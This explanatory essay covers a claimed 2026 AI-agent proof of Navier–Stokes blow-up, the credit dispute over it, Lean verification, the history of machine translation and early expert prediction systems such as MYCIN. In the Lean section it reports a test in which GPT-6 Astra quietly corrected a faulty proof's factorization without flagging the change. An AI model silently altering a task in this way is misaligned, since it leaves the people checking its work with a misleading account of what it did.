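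When a force f is allowed, any flow satisfies the first equation if f is defined as whatever the left side comes to. But when the speed goes to infinity, the terms on the left do too, and f normally goes with them. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the written proof, had to construct a flow in which these infinitely large terms cancel so exactly that f stays smooth.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. Let τ be the time left before the blow-up, and h a fixed positive number smaller than 1/100. The radius of the core shrinks like τ<sup>1/2</sup> and its height like τ<sup>1/2−h</sup>, while its speed grows like τ<sup>−1/2−h</sup>. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy of the core behaves like:

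(τ<sup>1/2</sup>)² × τ<sup>1/2−h</sup> × (τ<sup>−1/2−h</sup>)² = τ<sup>1/2−3h</sup>

The exponent is positive, so this energy falls to zero even as the speed becomes infinite. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and about ten times faster, and keeps roughly a tenth of its energy.

The cancellation fails in a ring around the core, where the vortex meets the calmer fluid outside. Maintaining the flow there would take an infinite force. The proof therefore adds rapid pulses in the ring, which draw energy from the difference in speed between neighboring layers of fluid. The pulses carry momentum across the ring, which supplies the missing force from inside the fluid. Further corrections remove the remaining errors.

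No one yet knows whether a fluid can blow up without any outside force. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper from the same month, proposes criteria for searching for such a flow.

### What people did and what the agents did

OpenAI's researchers began on 1 September, after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They ran many copies, or agents, of a model that was still in training and more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could exchange messages and run code. Groups of agents received different versions of each open Millennium problem. For example, some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they break down.

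The agents also worked on easier questions, including whether a fluid without viscosity, described by the Euler equations, can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that it can. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. By then, the agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages.

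The researchers chose the problem, redirected the effort and spread promising ideas, but according to OpenAI they did not supply the argument. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reports that the method cost millions of dollars.

### What the Lean code proves

Stan complained that OpenAI had announced the result on a press call, with nothing that outsiders could check. OpenAI soon published the paper and a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that people no longer had to take the company's word. GPT-6 Astra had produced and verified the Lean version in 17 hours. Cook (2026) thought this deserved more attention, writing in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that such proofs had until very recently been "excruciatingly tedious" to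 write.

In Lean, one writes the theorem, its definitions and every step of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms. If the check succeeds and the code contains no placeholders or extra assumptions, the theorem as written in the code is true, unless the kernel has a bug. A person still has to decide whether that theorem is the one mathematicians were asking about, which noze describes as the one remaining human step.

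The check does not cover the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. The model switched to the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who looked only at the successful check might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

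Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. At another point the code proves a different bound on the pressure by a different method. They conclude that the Lean code does not establish that the written proof is correct, so the paper needs the same review as any other. They do not claim that the proof is wrong.

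Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can solve. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so specialists can still compare one paper with one program, as the team did.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen himself thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem. One valid proof is enough for Simon's prediction, and the better-supported of the two is in the code.

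The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof two days after the announcement, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The institute's rules require a solution to be published and then to gain mathematicians' acceptance over two years, so the lack of a verdict in 2026 is not evidence against the result. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

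### The dispute over credit

The rumors that prompted OpenAI's work were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at the rival company Anthropic. The two had privately worked together, using several companies' language models to extend research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing blow-ups with an outside force. Buckmaster says that they obtained one for the Euler equations on 15 August and checked it in Lean a week later. They published it on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

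In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett (2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI heard about this progress and then used the same method on the full problem. Few people were trying to break the equations with a smooth force, so Buckmaster became suspicious when he learned that OpenAI had done it. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied the allegation, saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Howlett writes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method, although Bubeck said that its Euler proof used totally different means.

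OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the forced Euler result. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. But the pair had been putting drafts into Codex, and the company "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the wider problem as whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If they can't, mathematicians may avoid systems that can clearly help them.

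The dispute affects whether the result fits the word "discover" in Simon's prediction. Even a vague rumor that a famous problem has been solved is valuable, because a company can use it to decide where to spend its money. People also came up with the idea of using a force. Still, Buckmaster and Alpöge had not announced a blow-up for the full Navier–Stokes equations, so OpenAI's agents had no finished proof to copy. The agents had also solved the unforced Euler problem, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not.

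### The October claims

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture grew out of the question of how little area a needle can sweep out while turning to point in every direction. Mathematicians had proved it only up to three dimensions.

Another claimed result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose there are n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. Better algorithms exist, but the hypothesis sets a limit on them. It says that for some number c greater than 1, no algorithm can always finish in fewer than about c<sup>n</sup> steps. If OpenAI is right, no such limit exists, although this wouldn't by itself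 provide an algorithm fast enough to be useful. OpenAI released the output for both results so that experts could start working out what they meant. Both remain claims until specialists confirm them.

The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving first that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics, and second that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. OpenAI claimed only the first part, so the prize problem remains open. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, a committee of five outside physicists that OpenAI convened checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a "very important milestone" but guessed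 that the mass gap was still far off. He also thought that people could have proved the first part by the 1990s if more had pursued the methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

The committee published about a million lines of Lean code. When the committee gave its verdict, the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished, and members said they "do not claim to fully understand" it. Many mathematicians dislike this way of working. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, critics complained that AI companies had flooded the field with nearly impenetrable papers and kept other results secret. According to Hindustan Times, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told the meeting that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

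The complaint about understanding resembles the one against Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem without anyone reading through all the cases, and a Lean proof is much easier to trust than a printout from 1976. People can also improve a bad explanation later. Quanta Magazine describes another 2026 proof, which Alpöge first presented so badly that he apologized for it. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a clearer version and did the computations himself. But a proof should also show why a theorem is true, so that others can reuse its ideas, and a successful check doesn't do that.

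Keeping the written argument secret is harder to defend. OpenAI can fairly answer that anyone may run the published code. But in Yang–Mills theory, much depends on whether the code defines the theory as mathematicians intend, and that definition is far more complicated than the Navier–Stokes equations. Five people chosen by the company have judged that it does. More people should examine the definition, and having the written argument would make that easier.

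### Which event met the prediction

Simon's deadline was 14 November 1967. The table compares four candidates with his wording.

| Event | Time after the deadline | New theorem? | Who found the proof? | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist's shorter proof, 1956 | before it | no | program | slight |
| Four-color theorem, 1976 | almost 9 years | yes | people, with a computer checking cases | great |
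| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 29 years | yes | program, after people had simplified the problem | modest |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up, 2026 | almost 59 years | yes | AI agents, with people directing the effort | great |

The Navier–Stokes result is the first on this list that clearly meets every part of the forecast's wording. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls it by far the most important proof by an AI model, if it holds up. One could argue instead for the Euler result from a few days earlier, or for another open problem that AI solved in 2026, but the forecast would still have come true more than 58 years late.

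Counting the proof of the Robbins conjecture would cut the delay to 29 years, about the same as in chess, and Simon could have cited it when he defended his forecasts in 1998. But that is a lenient reading, because he had predicted an important theorem. Mathematicians routinely credit a discovery to whoever proves a conjecture that somebody else posed, so it asks too much to require that the machine also choose the question. None of the results in this section would qualify under that standard.

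## Translation: why language did not yield to rules

Almost four years before Simon made his ten-year forecast for chess, the organizers of a demonstration in New York predicted machine translation within five years. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English, taking six or seven seconds for each. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result an "unqualified success." *The New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page the next morning.

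### Six rules

Linguists at Georgetown University had given the program a dictionary of 250 words and six rules. The rules used numbered tags attached to the dictionary entries. For example, the Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of," and *nauka* means "science." The linguists gave *o* the tag 141 and *nauka* the tag 242. Whenever the program read 141, it looked back for a 241 or a 242. It printed "about" if it found 241 and "of" if it found 242, so *nauka o* came out as "science of." Other rules reversed two words, left out a word that English doesn't need, or added a word that English requires.

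The linguists had first tried the method on people. They gave the sentences and instructions to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials translated the sentences correctly. Simon's family would act out the Logic Theorist in much the same way two years later.

More than sixty sentences went through the machine. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs most of them from later accounts. Many are about chemistry and vary a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT" and "TNT is prepared out of coal." The linguists had written the sentences and then tagged the dictionary so that each would be translated correctly. The demonstration therefore couldn't show how well the rules would work on a text the linguists had never seen.

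Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence," machines might well be translating between several languages in important fields. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Each rule in the demonstration had covered about 42 words, and Dostert expected each to cover 200, so he was assuming that language would become more regular as the vocabulary grew.

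His forecast had a date, January 1959 at the latest, and a rough task, but it set no standard of quality.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, took up the first research post in machine translation in 1951, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A year after Dostert's deadline, Bar-Hillel (1960) used a very short story to explain what was going wrong, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In the story, little John is looking for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. The sentence that gives the box's location is "The box was in the pen."

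"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and French has a different word for each. Grammar can't settle which is meant in "The box was in the pen," because both are nouns and both fit the sentence. Suppose a linguist adds a rule, in the style of 1954, that translates "pen" as the enclosure whenever it follows "in the." The rule works for this sentence but fails on "The ink was in the pen." The linguist could make the rule depend on the thing inside, with one tag for ink and another for boxes, but then every noun in the dictionary would need a tag that in effect records how big the thing is. Readers choose the enclosure because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens.

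Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make this choice, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example. When colleagues suggested supplying the missing knowledge, he replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical." Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people infer facts they have never stored. Someone who knows a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end.

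Bar-Hillel was also answering Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started the field. Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who also draw on their own knowledge.

He thought partial success had misled his colleagues. If each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence has two English renderings on average, the sentence can have tens of thousands of versions. A program that leaves only four words in doubt, with three renderings each, cuts these to 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81. The remaining choices are the ones that require knowledge of the subject, even though the work looks nearly finished.

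Bar-Hillel argued that even if sentences like the one about the pen were rare in scientific papers, a person would have to correct the machine's output as long as some occurred. He advised researchers to accept this and design their systems for it. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) made the bolder forecast that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators," even for scientific texts.

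Claude Shannon made a similar diagnosis in 1963 but did not say "never." He judged the results so far "only mediocre," though perhaps good enough to give a reader the general idea, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought first-rate translation would need a machine with "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text, and he expected that to be a formidable step requiring significant innovation.

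### The committee

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to advise the three American agencies that had been paying for the research: the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. Its chairman was John Pierce, who had spoken alongside Shannon on the 1961 panel.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) looked first at whether the government needed more translation, and found that it didn't. About 500 translators were registered for work with the employment service in Washington, and there were no requests for a full-time translator. The committee then examined the machines' output. One study had tested readers on three versions of Russian scientific documents, translated by a person, by the Air Force's machine, and by the machine with an editor's corrections. The table shows how readers of the machine versions did compared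 with readers of the human one.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The samples that ALPAC printed contain many examples of Bar-Hillel's problem. The Air Force's program translated a Russian biologist's phrase for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics," because one Russian word can mean cell or cage and another can mean tissue or fabric. A rival program printed the alternatives side by side, so a list of vegetables included "onion/bow."

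In 1962, after eight years' work, Georgetown's project tried to produce usable translations by having people correct the machine's output. This took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. ALPAC concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect." It recommended funding better dictionaries and other aids for human translators, as well as basic research on language using computers.

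Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years. The end was less sudden than people often say. Georgetown had received nothing after 1963, and projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas lasted into the 1970s. Hutchins puts American spending on translation research itself at $12 million to $13 million, so the famous figure of $20 million over a decade is probably too high. He criticizes ALPAC for comparing general-purpose programs, some of them unfinished, with the polished sentences of 1954, and for ignoring every use except the government's reading of Russian, but he agrees that the translations were poor. Nelson (1967) found few American institutions still working on machine translation.

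Rules did succeed where the language was narrow. From 1977 a Canadian program called METEO translated weather bulletins from English into French every day. Forecasters use a small vocabulary and the same few sentence patterns, so METEO's developers could write rules for nearly everything that came up.

### Learning from paired texts

The next method also came from IBM, where around 1990 a group of researchers stopped writing rules and gave a computer millions of sentences from the Canadian Parliament, which publishes its debates in English and French. With so much text in both languages, statistics could replace the linguists' dictionary, although *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) had argued against the "overestimation of statistics."

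A program can learn a word's translation by counting which words appear together in translated phrases. For example, it might be given *la maison* with "the house," and *la fleur* with "the flower." It starts by treating every match within a pair as equally likely. Because "the" appears with *la* twice, and "house" and "flower" only once each, the first pass gives "the" a 50 percent chance of being the translation of *la*, and the other two words 25 percent each. On the second pass, the program uses these figures to weight the matches, so *maison* gets more of the credit for "house" than *la* does. The chance that *la* means "the" rises to 60 percent, and the chance that *maison* means "house" rises from 50 to 57 percent. With further passes, both approach 100 percent.

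To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looks for the English sentence *e* that makes this product largest:

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor, estimated from English text alone, measures how likely anyone is to write the English sentence. The second, estimated from the paired texts, measures how well the words match. Suppose "I have hunger" matches *j'ai faim* with a score of 0.2 and "I am hungry" with only 0.05, but English writers use "I am hungry" a hundred times as often. Multiplying the two factors then gives "I am hungry" a score 25 times higher, so the system chooses it.

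The program thus learned from data how often each meaning occurs and which wording people prefer, which no list of rules had given it. Later versions matched short phrases instead of single words, and Google Translate worked this way when it launched in 2006. These programs still chose each phrase mainly by the words near it, so they had no good way to use a clue like a toy box mentioned two sentences earlier.

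### Neural networks and language models

In 2014 several groups built neural networks that translated whole sentences, and Google began switching its service to them in 2016. These networks turn each word into a long list of numbers. During training, a network reads a sentence, predicts the human translation one word at a time, and adjusts its numbers slightly after every error. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so what the network learns about "box" also applies to "crate", even if "crate" never appeared near "pen" in the training text.

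A mechanism called attention lets the network weigh every word of the original as it chooses each word of the translation. This was Weaver's proposal from 1949, except that the network also learns from examples which of the surrounding words matter, and for what. When Google's engineers tested their network against the old phrase-based system, raters found about 60 percent fewer errors in its translations on average.

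Large language models added the background knowledge, in effect supplying Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia without anyone having to write it. They learn mostly from text that nobody has translated, by predicting what comes next, and to predict well they have to learn a lot about toys, boxes and playpens. Computer scientists have tested this knowledge with sentences much like Bar-Hillel's. Someone translating "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French must know whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, because the two nouns have different genders. By 2019 the best language models answered more than 90 percent of such questions correctly. Bar-Hillel had said that no imaginable program could have this ability, though the results don't prove that the models understand size as people do.

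Using such a model is nothing like the work of 1954. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task (2026)* describes a system built from plain English instructions that contain no grammar rules. One prompt tells the model to translate a text, and the next tells it to translate the text again and make it better. Another asks a model to compare two versions and pick the more accurate one.

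### How good the translations are

Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its system had matched professionals at translating Chinese news into English. But the raters had judged isolated sentences, and half of the Chinese text had itself been translated from English, which made it easier to translate. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues at the University of Zurich showed professional translators whole documents, the translators preferred the human version.

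WMT, an annual conference that has compared translation systems since 2006, now uses full documents and texts first written in the source language. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Professional annotators marked errors and scored the translations in 15 language pairs. The system that came first by automatic scoring in all but one pair did considerably worse when people scored it.

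For each language pair, the organizers grouped the translations that raters could not reliably tell apart from the best. The human translation made this top group in only six of 15 pairs, so in the other nine at least one machine scored clearly higher than the professional. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the top group in 14 pairs. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had typically expected a machine to match a fluent amateur by about 2024, so their forecast was close for many languages.

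These rankings are relative, so a system can rank first with a translation that no publisher would accept. This matters most for languages like Maasai and Bhojpuri, both included in the test, because models have little text in either to learn from. The professional's version is also a single commissioned translation, and another translator might have done better.

Speech was the hardest type of text to translate, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes in them. Fiction was the easiest, although people usually think of it as the work in which human translators are safest from machine competition. But the English fiction was two chapters of an amateur's story from a fan site, and the organizers had selected especially difficult documents only for news, speech and social media, so the result is weak evidence about novels that depend on style. In specialized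 tests, the best systems still had trouble with unusual spelling, complicated sentences, technical terms and grammatical gender.

By 2026 raters were having trouble separating the best systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation (2026)* re-examined eight systems, seven of which WMT's ratings had put in a single group. A more detailed rating method sorted them into seven groups. Machines now beat the human translation on accuracy, though rankings depended on the rating method and which quality was measured. For its 2026 round, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare translations directly, and to test whether systems could follow a client's glossary, keep a web page's formatting, or preserve the tone of informal writing such as "yuhuuuuuu."

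The evidence that machine translation reaches professional quality is strong for everyday written text between widely used languages, but much weaker for rough speech, languages with little written material, and literature.

### Translators' jobs and pay

People adopted machine translation long before it matched professional quality. By 2016, when Google Translate was only beginning to use neural networks, it had more than 500 million users and translated over 100 billion words a day. Nobody would have paid a person to translate most of that text, such as a menu or a foreign news story. ALPAC had missed this demand because it counted only the documents that government offices ordered.

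The best study of employment is *Lost in Translation* (2025), by the Oxford economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes. They compared 695 local labor markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023, using searches for Google Translate to estimate how widely people in each area used it. Where use rose by one percentage point more, translator employment grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimate that the country would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translating jobs by 2023.

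The figure of 28,000 is an estimate of jobs that never appeared, not of translators dismissed. Searches are an imperfect measure, since areas with more searches for a translation tool may differ in other ways. Comparing many places over time still gives much better evidence than a national total, which mixes the effect of machines with growth in trade and immigration. The period ends just as language models were coming into use, so later losses may be larger.

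Evidence on pay is thinner. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 percent of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. Members chose whether to answer, and those who had lost work had more reason to. But lower pay is plausible because the job has changed. Agencies increasingly have a machine write the first draft and pay a translator less per word to correct it. Bar-Hillel described this division of labor in 1960, and translators have long had mixed opinions of it. When ALPAC had 22 of them try it, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier, and six noticed no difference.

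### Which side of the line

Dostert's forecast had not come true by its 1959 deadline. METEO fulfilled a small part of it 18 years later, for one pair of languages and one subject, and free online services fulfilled most of it in the 2000s. Bar-Hillel was right about the machines he knew and about the need for human editors, which lasted for decades. He was wrong to say "never", because he assumed that somebody would have to write down everything a translator knows.

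Translation is a weaker example of Pink's forecast than it seems. Although language is mainly a left-hemisphere ability, only the simplest parts of translation follow rules, such as weather bulletins, verb endings and tables of technical terms. Choosing the right sense of "pen" takes context, which Pink assigned to the right hemisphere. Machines became good translators only after engineers gave up on rules and let them learn context from text. Translation is therefore stronger evidence against Pink's list of safe abilities than for his claim about rule-based work.

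## Expert diagnosis: formulas, expert systems and radiologists

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl upset many of his colleagues with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of predicting how an illness will develop or what a person will do. Psychologists, psychiatrists and parole boards often have to make such predictions, and most of them read the file, talk to the person and form a judgment. A clerk could instead put a few facts from the file into a fixed formula. The book collected about 20 studies that had tried both methods. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, including one that Meehl had at first scored for the clinicians because of an error in its statistics.

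The oldest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, crime and number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

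### How a formula makes a diagnosis

In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested formulas on a common question in psychiatric hospitals of the time, whether a patient was psychotic (out of touch with reality) or neurotic (suffering from severe anxiety or similar troubles). His best-known formula uses five scales from the MMPI, a long true-or-false personality questionnaire on which the average score for each scale is 50:

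L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L measures a tendency to claim unlikely virtues, Pa measures paranoia, and Sc measures unusual thoughts and experiences. Hy measures physical complaints under stress, and Pt measures anxiety and obsession. The formula adds the first three scores and subtracts the other two. A total of 45 or more indicates psychosis, and a lower total indicates neurosis. A patient who scores 50, 68 and 74 on the first three scales and 62 and 70 on the other two has a total of 192 − 132 = 60, so the diagnosis is psychosis. A patient with scores of 46, 58, 65, 75 and 78, in the same order, has a total of 16, so the diagnosis is neurosis.

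The formula agreed with the hospitals' diagnoses about 70 percent of the time. Goldberg's 29 clinicians, working from the same scores, averaged about 62 percent, and the best reached 67. He also gave judges 861 practice trials with immediate feedback, but they were still much less accurate than a simple equation.

Goldberg later found part of the reason. He worked out a formula for each clinician that imitated that person's ratings as closely as possible, and every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The clinicians had sensible ideas about which scores mattered but applied them inconsistently, while a formula always gives the same result for the same scores. Grove and Meehl compare this with shopping, where nobody expects a cashier to estimate the bill by looking at the groceries.

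The formulas still needed people to observe the patient. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the psychologist Phyllis Wittman used a scale of 30 items, many of which were psychiatrists' own impressions. Across all 343 patients, her scale put about 81 percent in the right one of five outcome groups, while the staff's predictions were right for about 45 percent. The psychiatrists had made useful observations but were bad at combining them into a prediction.

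### The count of 136 studies

Grove later searched for every comparison published in English since the 1920s and found 136 usable studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. He counted a study as a win for one method if its lead was at least about as large as 60 percent correct against 50 percent. The formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues from 2000, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent.

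In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, which gave them an advantage. The eight studies in which they outperformed the formula had nothing obvious in common. Years of experience made little difference.

A formula can miss a rare but decisive fact. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the movies every week. If he has just broken his leg, any sensible person will ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find such exceptions too often. A few of these exceptions are surely real, but they were too rare to put the experts ahead in more than 8 of the 136 studies.

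Despite these results, most clinicians kept relying on their own judgment. Grove and Meehl mainly blame clinicians' education, since many had never heard of the research or learned to ask for such evidence. They also mention wounded pride, a belief that formulas dehumanize patients, and fear of losing jobs. For example, if two social workers with a formula and a supervisor could replace twenty who write reports for judges, the other eighteen would have reason to object.

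This explanation comes from two strong supporters of formulas, and it gives too little weight to practical obstacles. In 64 of the 136 studies the formula was only about as accurate as the experts, so its main advantage there was lower cost, and the savings would go to the employer. Somebody also had to develop a formula for each decision and collect the same facts about every case. Lenders, who began adopting credit scores in the late 1950s, had better reasons to make the effort because they handle thousands of similar applications, find out which borrowers fail to repay, and lose their own money when they guess wrong.

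### MYCIN

A formula like Goldberg's combines a few numbers. In the 1970s computer scientists tried to put much more of a specialist's knowledge into expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University with naming the work "knowledge engineering."

MYCIN, the best-known medical example, came from Stanford. It recommended antibiotics for severe infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN had about 500 rules. In plain English, one of them was:

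- IF the patient has a primary infection of the blood,
- AND the culture came from a part of the body that is normally sterile,
- AND the organism probably entered through the digestive tract,
- THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

The program used backward chaining, which means it worked backward from a possible conclusion, as the Logic Theorist had done. To use this rule, it needed the organism's route into the body, so it searched for other rules that concluded something about that route. Those rules had their own conditions, and when no rule could supply a fact, such as whether the patient had recently had surgery, the program asked the doctor. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's 1984 book, presents it as a strong result that such a simple method was enough for expert-level reasoning.

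The 0.7 is a certainty factor, on a scale where 1 means certainly true and −1 certainly false. Suppose the program is sure of the first two conditions, but only 0.8 sure of the third. It multiplies the weakest condition by the rule's own figure:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If a second rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.4, the program applies that figure to the remaining doubt:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.74

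More evidence therefore raises the certainty, but never above 1. After evaluating the possible organisms, MYCIN chose drugs that would cover the likely ones, taking into account the patient's allergies and other risks.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received. They did not know who had prescribed what, or that one prescriber was a computer.

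| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable | Cases accepted by most evaluators | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

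MYCIN had the highest score, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, but the best specialist received 50. With ten cases, that difference means nothing. The specialists' low scores show how much good doctors disagreed about these patients. In one case, four evaluators prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice. The test supports the more modest claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists when somebody else had examined the patient and written the summary.

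MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. The patients' own doctors covered every infection too, but gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. Yu and colleagues judged that one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

No hospital used MYCIN to treat patients. Its developers had planned to test it on the wards but never did, and they retired its medical rules in 1978, a year before the results of the blinded test appeared. MYCIN ran on a research computer with no connection to hospital records, so a doctor would have had to spend perhaps half an hour typing in answers, when a colleague could have given an opinion by telephone. Yu and colleagues also left open questions that a higher score would not have settled: what the program would cost, whether doctors would accept it, and who would be legally responsible for its advice.

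### The expert-system boom

Expert systems had more success in business. In 1980 the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation began using R1, which John McDermott had written at Carnegie Mellon University. Customers could order computers in many combinations of parts, and a missing cable or too little cabinet space delayed delivery. R1 checked each order and filled in what was missing. Russell and Norvig estimate in their textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, that R1 was saving Digital about $40 million a year by 1986. They also credit the chemical company DuPont's 100 expert systems with saving about $10 million a year in total, far less per system than R1.

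In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge. Its goals included a machine that could make at least 100 million logical inferences a second and a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 percent accuracy. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth and that Japan might dominate the industry that processed it. American companies formed a research consortium in response to the project, and Britain restored AI funding it had cut in the 1970s.

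The Japanese project built fast parallel computers for logical inference, but few companies wanted them because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper in the meantime. In June 1992, as the ten-year project was ending, the translation goal was still far off, and the government offered the project's software free to anyone.

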